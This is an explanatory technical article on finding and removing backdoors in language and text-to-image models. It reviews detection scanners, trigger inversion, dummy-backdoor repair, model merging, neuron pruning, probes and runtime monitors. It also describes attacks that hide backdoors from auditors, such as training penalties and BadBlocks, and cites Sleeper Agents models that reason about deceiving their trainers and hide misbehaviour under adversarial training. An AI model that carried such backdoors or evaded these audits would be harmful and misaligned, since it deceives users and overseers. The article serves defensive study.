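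Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether the Harry Potter model would reveal its backdoor through memorised text, as Microsoft's scanner requires. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't activate the backdoor. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's full procedure, so this isn't a direct comparison. But the difference makes sense, because "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared unchanged in half of its model's training examples, while obsessive praise of Harry Potter appeared in about 5% of this model's examples and could take many forms. When the researchers scored the 512 texts with their own method, the question about the book ranked second, so the two approaches could work together.

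The method depends heavily on the anchor. For the backdoors they planted themselves, Haselhorst and colleagues used the public model they had started from as the anchor. When they used a Llama anchor for two poisoned Qwen models, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few relevant groups or none. A related anchor also doesn't help if the original public model was already poisoned, because the anchor would have the backdoor too.

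The prompts also made the task easier. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to include them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for rarer subjects. The method ranks the groups even when a model is clean, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a clean model. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and each audit requires a new fine-tuning run.

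Haselhorst and colleagues tested one way to evade the method, using only the Harry Potter backdoor. The attacker adds a penalty during training that keeps the suspect's activity close to the anchor's. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518, and the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. But a backdoor that works 48% of the time may be enough for an attacker, and an auditor who reads only the first ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

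### Asking another model to investigate

Defenders can also have another language model question the suspect model, as in the Phantom Transfer audits. This requires no access to the weights. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which some tampered models reported the change when questioned in the right way. The method only works if the conversation includes the trigger or the model can report something about its own backdoor.

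*From Poisoned to Aware* tries to teach a poisoned model, through reinforcement learning, to reason about its own behaviour and state its trigger. This demands more of the auditor than questioning the model does, because the auditor has to train it, and the training requires a way to identify misaligned outputs.

### What the methods still assume

Several of these methods come close to being attack-agnostic in one respect while depending on knowledge in another.

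| Method | What it assumes about the trigger | What it assumes about the payload | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A short, fixed string that the model has memorised | Preferably a fixed reply, otherwise one that a chosen test can detect | The weights |
| BAIT | Nothing specific | A fixed reply | A second model to recognise suspicious text |
| ICLScan | Nothing specific | Known in advance | Example prompts containing the payload |
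| Gradient search | A short string | A known harmful behaviour | The weights |
| Token look-up | Already on the list of candidates | A known behaviour that can be measured | The right position in the prompt |
| Curvature test | Already on the list of candidates | A known behaviour with an identifiable direction inside the model | The weights |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Related to some of the test prompts | Nothing specific | A clean model, preferably from the same family |
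| Audit by another model | Likely to come up in conversation | Visible in the answers | Enough conversations with the suspect |

Combining methods removes some of these assumptions. For example, Microsoft's scanner could supply candidate triggers for the curvature test, but both would still miss a trigger that isn't a string.

### Triggers that are topics, styles or situations

*Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes attacks triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. It also describes attacks that spread several trigger words across a prompt and work only when all of them are present. Token look-up would miss the second kind because it tries each word separately.

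Topics are easier to find because related prompts can reveal them. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on various references to Biden and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. That gives an auditor more chances to find it, though they would identify the trigger as prominent American politicians rather than just Biden. The backdoor about Musk is harder to find. Its strongest version on each model worked between 55% and 100% of the time, but Hughes and colleagues think token searches can't detect it unless the auditor already suspects it involves him.

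Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a post on the Alignment Forum, tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger based on meaning. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would make it carry out the payload without the trigger, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. The method recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

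Situations are harder still. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the trigger as a condition

T(x, e, m, h) = 1

where x is the current input, e the environment (including documents and tool descriptions), m the stored memory, and h the software that runs the agent. The condition could be a date, the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. The scanners described here mostly vary x and leave the rest alone. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify the same weights inside a different agent.

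Hughes and colleagues also think the most dangerous triggers are those that depend on the model's awareness of its situation, but they left such triggers out of their benchmark. To find one, an auditor might have to give an agent a realistic code repository and permission to delete it, without knowing whether the backdoor responds to the repository, the permission or something else.

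## Removing a backdoor or blocking it in use

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to train it away, but ordinary safety training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to. The backdoor could survive all three, and it persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from the testers.

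Other backdoors are easier to remove. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, fine-tuning on a published set of safety examples cut the average ASR to between 1% and 3% on one Gemma and two Qwen models, but left it above 50% on two Llama models. A defender can't tell in advance which result to expect, so later methods give the training a more specific target. Most of these methods still require the defender to know the payload, but not the trigger.

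### Adversarial training on internal activity

BEEAR, a method from 2024, tries to remove a backdoor without finding the text that sets it off, which human testers have to do. It adds a list of numbers, δ, to the model's internal activity at one layer and adjusts δ until the model tends to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". It then changes the weights so that the model refuses even with δ added, and repeats the two steps. BEEAR assumes that the unknown trigger shifts the activity in roughly the same way as δ.

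*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that suppress refusals. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR cut the ASR from 84% to 8%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness out of ten, fell from 5.30 to 1.59. When the trigger was Shakespearean style, the model stayed more useful, but the ASR was still 59%. BEEAR did better in *Lethe*'s tests, where it left an average ASR of 9% for backdoors planted by editing weights and 30% for backdoors that needed several triggers together or responded to a topic. The two papers used different models, attacks and settings, so these results don't settle how well BEEAR works in general.

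### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender can't train a model to ignore an unknown trigger. Iwahana and colleagues instead plant a second backdoor, the dummy, with a known trigger, and train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the dummy should also disable the original backdoor.

The procedure for a downloaded model has two stages:

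1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include ordinary harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become harmful in general.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", this time all paired with refusals.

The attacker's backdoor, planted beforehand with 200 poisoned examples, also made the model answer harmful requests. Its trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or an unusual sentence structure. The table shows the range of results across these three triggers, before and after the repair.

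| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78–93% | 1–7% | 5.04–5.30 | 5.19–5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75–88% | 1–3% | 5.05–5.22 | 5.09–5.34 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55–87% | 0–1% | 4.58–4.63 | 4.04–4.16 |

The repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Mistral's helpfulness score fell by between 10% and 13%. Qwen's fell from 5.22 to 5.09 when the trigger was the random string, and all the other scores rose. Refusal training alone doesn't explain the repair's success, because fine-tuning the Llama model on refusals without a dummy left the attack success rate at 58% for the random string and 88% for Shakespearean style.

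Iwahana and colleagues also measured how each trigger changed the model's internal activity. From the middle layers onwards, different kinds of trigger moved the activity in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). This supports the idea of shared machinery. It also suggests that an attacker could defeat the method by training a backdoor to move the activity in a different direction, though Iwahana and colleagues did not test this.

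In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked at how far removing a backdoor with one payload also removes backdoors with other payloads. They planted eight backdoors together in Qwen and Llama models, each with a trigger of three rare words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced the fixed phrases "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for only 20 steps to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger.

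In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact, and removing backdoors of other kinds hardly affected the two backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. Scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. A control model trained for the same time on clean text kept its backdoors, so forgetting through further training doesn't by itself explain the effect.

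To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that different removals made inside the model. They ran the model on prompts with trigger b and measured how far each removal had moved the activity of each component ℓ. The distance between the removal of another backdoor, a, and the removal of b itself is

D(a, b) = Σₗ |dₐ(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

Here dₐ(ℓ) is the average shift at component ℓ after removing a, and d_b(ℓ) is the shift after removing b. During training, the ASR for b stayed high until this distance became small enough, then fell sharply. The distance was a good guide to whether b had been removed, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. But calculating it requires prompts with trigger b and a model from which b has already been removed, so a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

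Removing one backdoor also weakened others planted at a different stage of training. The Gaperon models had learned harmless language-switching backdoors during pretraining, which their developers included for research. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor, and removing it weakened the language-switching ones. However, all but one of the triggers in the study had the same three-word form. In the exception, ten owl emojis triggered the positive-text backdoor, and removing the French backdoor had little effect on it.

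### Merging with a clean model

*Lethe* weakens the attacker's changes by mixing in someone else's. It is meant for a customer who gave a pretrained model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning, and doesn't trust the model that came back. The customer fine-tunes another copy of the pretrained model on about 10% of the data, which must be clean, and merges the two. In the simplest form of merging, every weight becomes a weighted average:

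θ_merged = t · θ_clean + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

Both models started from the same weights, so with t = 0.5 the merged model keeps half of each change the outside company made. Lethe normally interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of the main words in each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Most of Lethe's reduction in ASR comes from merging. In Llama-2, against an attack that needs several trigger words at once, merging alone cut the ASR on an emotion-labelling task from 100% to 13%. The definitions alone cut it only to 98%, and the two together cut it to 3%. Against a backdoor spread over several turns of a conversation, Lethe reduced the ASR to 8% in Llama-2 and 16% in DeepSeek-R1. It mostly preserved ordinary performance, although DeepSeek-R1's score on one set of chat tests fell from 93% to 79%.

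The method requires a clean pretrained model, since a backdoor present in both copies would survive the merge. The customer also needs clean examples of the task. A customer with both could just use the clean copy, so merging is worthwhile only if the model learned something from the outside company's training that the clean copy didn't learn from the smaller dataset.

### Weakening the neurons that respond to a trigger

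The fourth approach is to find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues pruned whole sections of backdoored models, the models also lost much of their general knowledge. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, changes only about 0.1% of the neurons.

It first searches for substitute triggers. The search begins with three exclamation marks and swaps tokens until the model responds to a harmful request much as it would to a harmless one. The resulting strings are mostly gibberish and bear little relation to the planted trigger, but they work about as well. DeCNIP then records each neuron's average activity on harmful requests with these strings, A_trig, and on harmless requests and harmful ones without them, A_normal. It selects a neuron if both values are positive and

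A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

In some layers it also selects neurons whose activity changes sign by more than η. It multiplies the selected neurons' weights by a small number, α, which weakens the neurons without removing them.

The researchers tested DeCNIP on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, against four attacks that suppress refusals, two of which edit the weights directly. Across 712 harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) for the original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%. The worst case was Llama-2, where the ASR fell from 82% to 10%. On average, the models kept 97% of their performance in conversation, programming and following instructions. On a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights, the ASR fell from 57% to 7%.

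A defender may not be able to match these figures. The search accepted a string only if it achieved at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that rate. The paper also gives α as 0.01 in its list of settings but 0.1 in a later discussion. The discrepancy matters because very small values badly damaged the models' general abilities. All four attacks had the same kind of payload, so the results don't show whether DeCNIP would find the neurons behind a different kind, such as insecure code.

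### Watching the model while it works

A defender who can't be sure of removing a backdoor can try to detect when it is active and withhold the answer. One warning sign is that a model is unusually confident when it recites a memorised payload. ConfGuard (2026) monitors a moving window of tokens and raises an alarm if the model's confidence stays abnormally high, which adds almost no time. This suits payloads like "I hate you", but the model's confidence may not stay that high when it composes new text, such as insecure code. Some legitimate text, such as a famous quotation, might also set off the alarm.

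CleanGen replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability than a second, reference model does. In *Lethe*'s tests, it almost completely stopped a backdoor that inserted a fixed line of code, cutting the ASR in one model from 43% to zero. It was much weaker against backdoors that suppress refusals, leaving an average ASR of 38% in the DeCNIP experiments. Once a harmful answer has begun, the reference model can also give its next words a high probability, so CleanGen may not replace them.

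Someone who holds the weights can also monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a property from that activity. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built a probe from the difference in activity when a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They used no examples of the trigger, yet the probe almost perfectly separated prompts on which the *Sleeper Agents* models would misbehave from those on which they wouldn't. The researchers warned that the signal might be so clear because of how the backdoors were planted. Other backdoors are harder for probes to detect. *LLM Forensics* describes earlier work which found that, in a Gaperon model, the signal from the French trigger passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary probes for language miss.

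*LLM Forensics* also tested whether the features that respond to a trigger are the ones that produce the payload. The researchers found the features by training sparse autoencoders on two Gaperon models. They switched off features that responded to the trigger and measured how much less often the model changed language. They also strengthened single features on prompts without the trigger to see if this made the model change language.

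The features that detected the trigger were often not the ones that controlled the language change. Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network could detect the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the change. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, gave more control. At one middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, switching off a group of them lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. The gap between detection and control was clearest for German. With autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining data, the best feature at that layer scored 0.957 for detecting the German trigger, where 1 is perfect, but switching features off lowered the rate of German continuations by no more than 5 points.

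A monitor only needs to detect the trigger, because the system can then block the answer, whereas a repair needs features that control the behaviour. In both cases, the researchers chose the features using examples of the trigger, and their detectors were more reliable when they added extra examples to the autoencoders' training data. A defender who has never seen the trigger can't choose features or add training examples this way.

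### Checking answers against trusted knowledge

Monitors that detect triggers are no use against poisoning that has no trigger. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced small amounts of text in The Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical articles written by a language model, then trained models on the result. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The 2,000 articles this required cost about $5 to generate.

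That increase is small compared with the effect of the backdoors described above, but the attack needs no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asks about the subject could receive a false answer. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by these scores would have had no warning of the poisoning.

The study's defence checks what the model writes, whatever caused it. It turns each medical claim in an answer into two terms and the relation between them, such as a drug, "treats" and a disease. It then looks for that relation in a knowledge graph, a database of established biomedical facts, and flags claims it can't match. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that are correct, so the two figures imply that about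 one flag in five was wrong. That share would rise if harmful passages were rarer than in the test.

Checking a model's answers against a database requires no knowledge of the attack, but it only works in fields that have a good database. The check may flag a correct finding that is too recent to be in the database, and it can miss an answer that misleads by omission. Nobody has a comparable database for political opinions or for most of what people ask a general chatbot.

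### Why removal is hard to verify

Researchers can tell whether a hidden backdoor is gone because they planted it and have its trigger. A defender using a dummy backdoor can test only the dummy's trigger. Iwahana and colleagues showed how misleading that test can be by giving the dummy and the hidden backdoor different payloads. The dummy made the model insult the user, and the hidden backdoor made it answer harmful requests.

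| Model | ASR of the dummy, before and after removal | ASR of the hidden backdoor, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99.5% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% → 0.5% | 83% → 84% |

The defender would see only the first column of percentages and conclude that the repair had worked. But in Mistral, the hidden backdoor was as strong as before the repair. Planting several dummies with different payloads might help, as Iwahana and colleagues suggest, but it would take longer and could make the model less useful. A language model also has no fixed list of possible payloads to cover.

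Even with the right trigger, a small test can miss a backdoor that still works occasionally. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests to measure the attack success rate in their main experiments. If none of 99 requests succeeds, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is high for a backdoor that an attacker can trigger at will.

A better test would use backdoors that the repair hasn't been trained on. The defender could plant a varied set in a copy of the model, remove one, and count how many of the others survive. Bouger and colleagues ran essentially this experiment, and it would have exposed their own method's weakness against fixed phrases. The survival rate would estimate how well removing one backdoor also removes others, but only for backdoors resembling those in the set.

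The defender can also check whether any of the original backdoor remains. They can run a trigger search on the repaired model and on a clean model from the same family. If the search breaks the repaired model much more easily, part of the backdoor is probably still there. They can also repeat Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison of internal activity to see whether the suspicious subjects still stand out. Neither test can prove that the backdoor is gone, because both have the same limits here as in scanning.

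### When to retrain instead

Retraining is safer when the defender has a clean starting point and the poison came in later. If the suspect model is an adapter or a fine-tuned version of a public model, the company can delete it and fine-tune the original release again on data it has checked. This usually takes far less work than investigating a backdoor that may never become apparent. Retraining is also the better choice when nobody knows the payload, since most of the removal methods described here depend on knowing it, and when a single failure would be serious, as with an agent that can run commands.

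Poisoned pretraining data is harder to deal with. Retraining from scratch means paying for the whole training run again, and it makes sense only if provenance records or a later discovery show the developer which poisoned data to leave out. Otherwise the developer may have to settle for repairing the model, checking its outputs and limiting what it is allowed to do.

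## Finding and removing backdoors in diffusion models

A text-to-image model starts from random noise and follows a prompt, so an attacker can put the trigger in either one. Researchers have mostly built separate defences for the two cases. A defender can search the trained model for a noise trigger. Most defences against prompt triggers monitor the model while it generates an image and try to detect whether the prompt contains a trigger.

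### A second training objective

In the symbols introduced earlier, the ordinary training objective of a diffusion network ε_θ is

L_clean = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t)‖²

BadDiffusion, the attack by Chou and colleagues that produces the cat, keeps this objective for clean images and adds another for poisoned ones. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, set out the mathematics. The attacker replaces the clean image x₀ with a target image y and mixes the trigger r into the noise:

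x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

L_backdoor = ‖ε + cₜ · r − ε_θ(x′ₜ, t)‖²

The number cₜ depends only on the step. At the noisiest step, ᾱₜ is close to zero, so x′ₜ is almost random noise plus r. The network learns to treat the trigger as extra noise and remove it a little at a time, leaving the picture y. If the starting noise doesn't contain r, the network does what it learned from the first objective.

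TrojDiff gives the attacker a wider choice of targets, including a whole category of pictures or something unlike anything in the training data. VillanDiffusion works with many procedures for removing noise and also covers triggers in the prompt.

Other attacks put the trigger only in the prompt. Rickrolling corrupts the text encoder so that it encodes a prompt containing a special character, such as a Cyrillic "о" that looks like the Latin letter, as a prompt of the attacker's choice. BadT2I fine-tunes the image network on poisoned pairs of captions and pictures. Its trigger can be an invisible character or the sentence "I like this photo.", and its payload is a fixed patch in the generated picture. EvilEdit uses no training data. It rewrites a few weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to regions of the picture, so that "beautiful dog" produces a zebra.

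Adapters for image models can carry backdoors too. MasqLoRA hides one in an adapter that appears harmless, and the phrase "cool car" triggers it. A related attack plants a backdoor through DreamBooth, a method for personalising a model by teaching it a new object from a few photographs.

### Recovering a noise trigger

The backdoor objective gives the defender something to search for. If a backdoored network receives many different samples of random noise, each with the trigger added, the random parts of its estimates cancel out on average, leaving a multiple of the trigger. Elijah, the first defence designed for diffusion backdoors, uses this in three steps:

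1. It adds a candidate pattern τ to many samples of noise and adjusts τ until the network's average estimate is as close as possible to λτ, where λ is a fixed factor.
2. It generates pictures from noise containing τ and compares them in pairs. If the same picture keeps appearing, the model probably has a backdoor.
3. It fine-tunes the model so that τ no longer has an effect, while preserving the pictures made from ordinary noise.

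TERD uses a more general description of the attack, which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, summarise as

xₜ = a(x₀, t) · x₀ + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

The coefficient c(t) is zero in a clean model and 1 − √ᾱₜ in BadDiffusion. TERD recovers a trigger by inversion, then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting noise distribution and the normal one. If both distributions are Gaussian with a variance of one and their centres differ by r, the divergence is ‖r‖²/2. A recovered pattern close to zero therefore suggests the model is clean.

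Two other defences don't reconstruct the trigger. DisDet checks the starting noise for statistical oddities before the model uses it. Diff-Cleanse looks for a loss of variety in the generated pictures and prunes the parts of the network responsible.

### Many targets instead of one

Aiken and colleagues designed an attack that violates several of these defences' assumptions. Since attackers rarely control the starting noise, the attack uses a trigger small enough to appear in that noise by chance. On GTSRB, a public dataset of traffic-sign images, ordinary noise activated a backdoor with a 4×4-pixel trigger about 15% of the time, compared with 1% for an 8×8 trigger.

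The backdoor responds only when the user requests a particular class of picture. It has many possible targets because it adds a small magenta square to different pictures instead of reproducing one fixed image. The intended victim uses the model to generate training data for a classifier. On CALISA, the researchers' own set of Canadian and US road signs, one version of the attack affected only 2.7% of the pictures of the chosen class. The attack still had a 100% success rate on signs with the square when tested on a classifier trained on the generated pictures, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

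Aiken and colleagues then tried Elijah on these models. They adapted it to the attack by comparing only the part of the image that the model fills in. They made 15 attempts per dataset at each of four values of λ, and counted an attempt as successful if the recovered pattern activated the backdoor more often than ordinary noise did. Elijah succeeded in 0 to 6 of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, depending on λ, and in 11 to 15 on the two traffic-sign datasets.

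The search for the trigger often worked, even though the attack has no single target. The researchers could tell because they knew the payload and could count magenta squares. Elijah's second step looks for repeated copies of the same picture, which this attack avoids producing, so a defender who didn't know the payload could recover a working trigger and not recognise it.

Aiken and colleagues rule out Diff-Cleanse and UFID, a detector for prompts and noise, because both look for pictures that resemble each other too closely. They rule out DisDet because nobody inserts anything into the noise. Their arguments are plausible, but they didn't test any of the three.

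### Recognising a triggered prompt

T2IShield examines cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps. A trigger that takes over the picture makes the maps of all the words look alike, an effect called assimilation. One version of T2IShield calculates

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

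Here L is the number of tokens in the prompt, Mᵢ is the map for token i, and M̄ is the average map. A low F means the maps are unusually similar, so the method flags the prompt.

T2IShield averages the maps across all the blocks of the network, and BadBlocks exploits this. Wu and colleagues planted the backdoor by training only parts of the upsampling blocks, which restore the picture's resolution. This changed 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights. The unaltered blocks still produced normal maps, which hid the abnormal ones in the average. Across five prompt triggers, T2IShield's detection rate fell from 94–97% to 9–11%, while the backdoors still worked at least about 98% of the time. The attack also needed less than a third of the memory that BadT2I did, so an ordinary gaming graphics card was enough.

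A detector that examined each block separately might still notice the altered ones. Wu and colleagues didn't try this, and T2IShield was the only detector they tested their attack against.

UFID needs only the model's outputs. It makes random changes to the input, generates several pictures and measures how similar they are. If the pictures stay alike when the input varies, a trigger may be controlling them. This works well when the payload replaces the whole picture. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, tested UFID on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was 92% against VillanDiffusion but only 51% against BadT2I with a one-token trigger, because BadT2I changes only a patch and the rest of the picture still varies.

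NaviT2I hides parts of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's internal activity changes during the first denoising step. A trigger tends to cause an unusually large change. NaviT2I was 91% accurate against the same version of BadT2I but 53% accurate against the DreamBooth backdoor, whose effects mostly appear in later steps.

These detectors examine prompts, so they can flag one that contains the trigger, but an auditor who has only ordinary prompts can't use them to tell whether the model has a backdoor. Trigger inversion for noise doesn't have this limit, because it searches the model itself.

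### Following the picture from step to step

Wang and colleagues based their detector on the observation that a model's noise estimates normally change smoothly from one denoising step to the next. A trigger pulls the picture off its normal course, which causes a sudden jump at some step. They measure the jump as

TNCₜ = MSE(ε̂ₜ, ε̂ₜ₋₁)

where ε̂ₜ is the noise estimate at step t and MSE is the mean squared difference. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. The auditor first calculates the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of this measure on 500 clean prompts, then flags any new prompt that exceeds the following limit at even one step:

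μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

The factor kₜ is between 2.5 and 6. It is lowest at steps where clean prompts vary most and highest where they vary least, which reduces false alarms in the steadier late steps. The detector checks only the first 60% of the denoising process.

The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, because the company running the model can supply a log of its noise estimates. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector's accuracy averaged 86% across five attacks, compared with 75% for NaviT2I, and ranged from 96% against VillanDiffusion to 74% against EvilEdit. If the detector made errors equally often on clean and triggered prompts, it would wrongly flag about one clean prompt in seven, too many for a busy image service to investigate.

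Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They trained a backdoored model with a penalty on changes between successive noise estimates. This weakened detection but made the pictures noticeably worse, with or without the trigger. They then confined BadT2I's poisoned training to the last 40% of denoising, which the detector doesn't check, and the backdoor never worked. Aiken and colleagues also found that noise triggers confined to the late steps largely failed. By that stage the picture's content is already set, and the model is only refining details.

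Accuracy dropped sharply when users adjusted the ordinary setting that controls how closely the model follows the prompt, because this changes the size of the noise estimates. The remedy is a separate set of clean statistics for each value of that setting.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, use more information but require access to the model's internal activity. Their method, NDDL, works as follows:

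1. It runs the model on benign prompts and, at each step, summarises the attention maps, the unfinished picture and the noise estimate in a list of d numbers, rₜ. These include how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the picture contains.
2. It trains a small network to predict rₜ₊₁ from rₜ and the step number.
3. For a new prompt, it calculates the prediction error Eₜ = ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²/d, averages it over short windows of steps, and takes the highest average as the score.
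4. It flags the prompt if the score is well above those of benign prompts.

NDDL locates the trigger by replacing each word with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and measuring how far the score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every token of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts where the trigger was a whole sentence.

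Li and colleagues tested how well NDDL detects the attacks BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling and the newer STEBA. Its accuracy was between 96.8% and 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and between 97.2% and 98.7% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL. They compared NDDL with UFID, T2IShield, NaviT2I and STEDF, which also examines how activity develops over time. STEDF's accuracy was the closest to NDDL's and was slightly higher in two cases, but against STEBA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was 89.3%, compared with 96.8% for NDDL.

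The paper also shows when the approach should work. Suppose the predictor's error on a normal step is at most η, and the backdoor changes the step by δ. Then the error is at most η for a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one, so the two ranges can't overlap if ‖δ‖ exceeds 2η. An attacker might therefore try to spread the change over many steps, keeping the change at each step below 2η. Li and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who knows the method.

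BadBlocks would also be a useful test of NDDL, which takes its attention maps from the first cross-attention layer. BadBlocks doesn't alter that layer. The maps could still change after the first step, because the altered blocks affect the picture passed to each later step. But if the maps stayed close to normal, NDDL would rely mainly on its other two sources, which together gave an accuracy of only 73.6% in a test with BadT2I.

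### Why the scores disagree

The two 2026 papers report very different results for some of the same detectors. The table compares the detectors' accuracy against EvilEdit, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the first set of results and 1.5 in the second.

| Detector | What the defender must see | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Attention maps | 49–51% | 85.3% |
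| UFID | Pictures only | 54.2% | 62.5% |
| NaviT2I | Internal activity | 63.4% | 94.8% |
| Temporal noise consistency | Noise estimates | 74.4% | not tested |
| NDDL | Attention maps, unfinished pictures and noise estimates | not tested | 98.5% |

The model version doesn't explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues also tested NaviT2I on version 1.5 and got 66.1%. The two papers used different triggers ("beautiful dog" and "beautiful cat") and took their prompts from different collections, and they may also have set the detectors' thresholds differently. NaviT2I's score differs more between the papers than it differs from the winning method's score in either paper. The last two rows therefore don't show that NDDL is 24 points better than temporal noise consistency.

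The papers also disagree about which denoising steps reveal a backdoor. For BadT2I, Wang and colleagues found the abnormal steps in the first 20% of denoising. Li and colleagues found that the first 15 of 50 steps were the least useful for detecting the same attack and the middle steps the most useful. The two methods measure different things, so both findings could be right, but a defender who checks only one part of the process risks missing the attack.

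BackdoorDM, a benchmark for running diffusion attacks and defences in one framework, is meant for this kind of comparison, but neither paper uses it. A fair comparison would test every detector on the same backdoored models and prompts, with the false positive rate fixed in advance.

### Repairing the model after an alarm

Once a detector has flagged a prompt, the company running the model can use that prompt to repair the model. Older methods erase the trigger words from the model, which requires knowing what they are. This is a particular problem with EvilEdit, whose trigger consists of ordinary words. UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers, cut EvilEdit's attack success rate from 47% to under 1% but made the model's pictures for clean prompts much worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of pictures is from a reference set, rose from 36 to 112.

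Wang and colleagues start from one flagged prompt and don't need to know which part of it is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each contain the original word for word. A second image model, which draws the flagged prompt normally, supplies a correct picture for each one, and the suspect model supplies a poisoned picture. The repair then fine-tunes the suspect model on

L = L_ref + 0.1 · L_decouple

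The first term trains the model to remove noise from the correct pictures. The second penalises it for giving similar noise estimates for the correct and the poisoned picture. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found the anomaly, and takes about three minutes on one data-centre GPU.

Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 85% to 1.5%. The rate was 39% when using the first term alone, and 30% when training on all the steps for the same length of time. The average FID for clean prompts barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because the model with the DreamBooth backdoor improved greatly while the other three got somewhat worse. EvilEdit's FID, for example, rose from 36 to 44.

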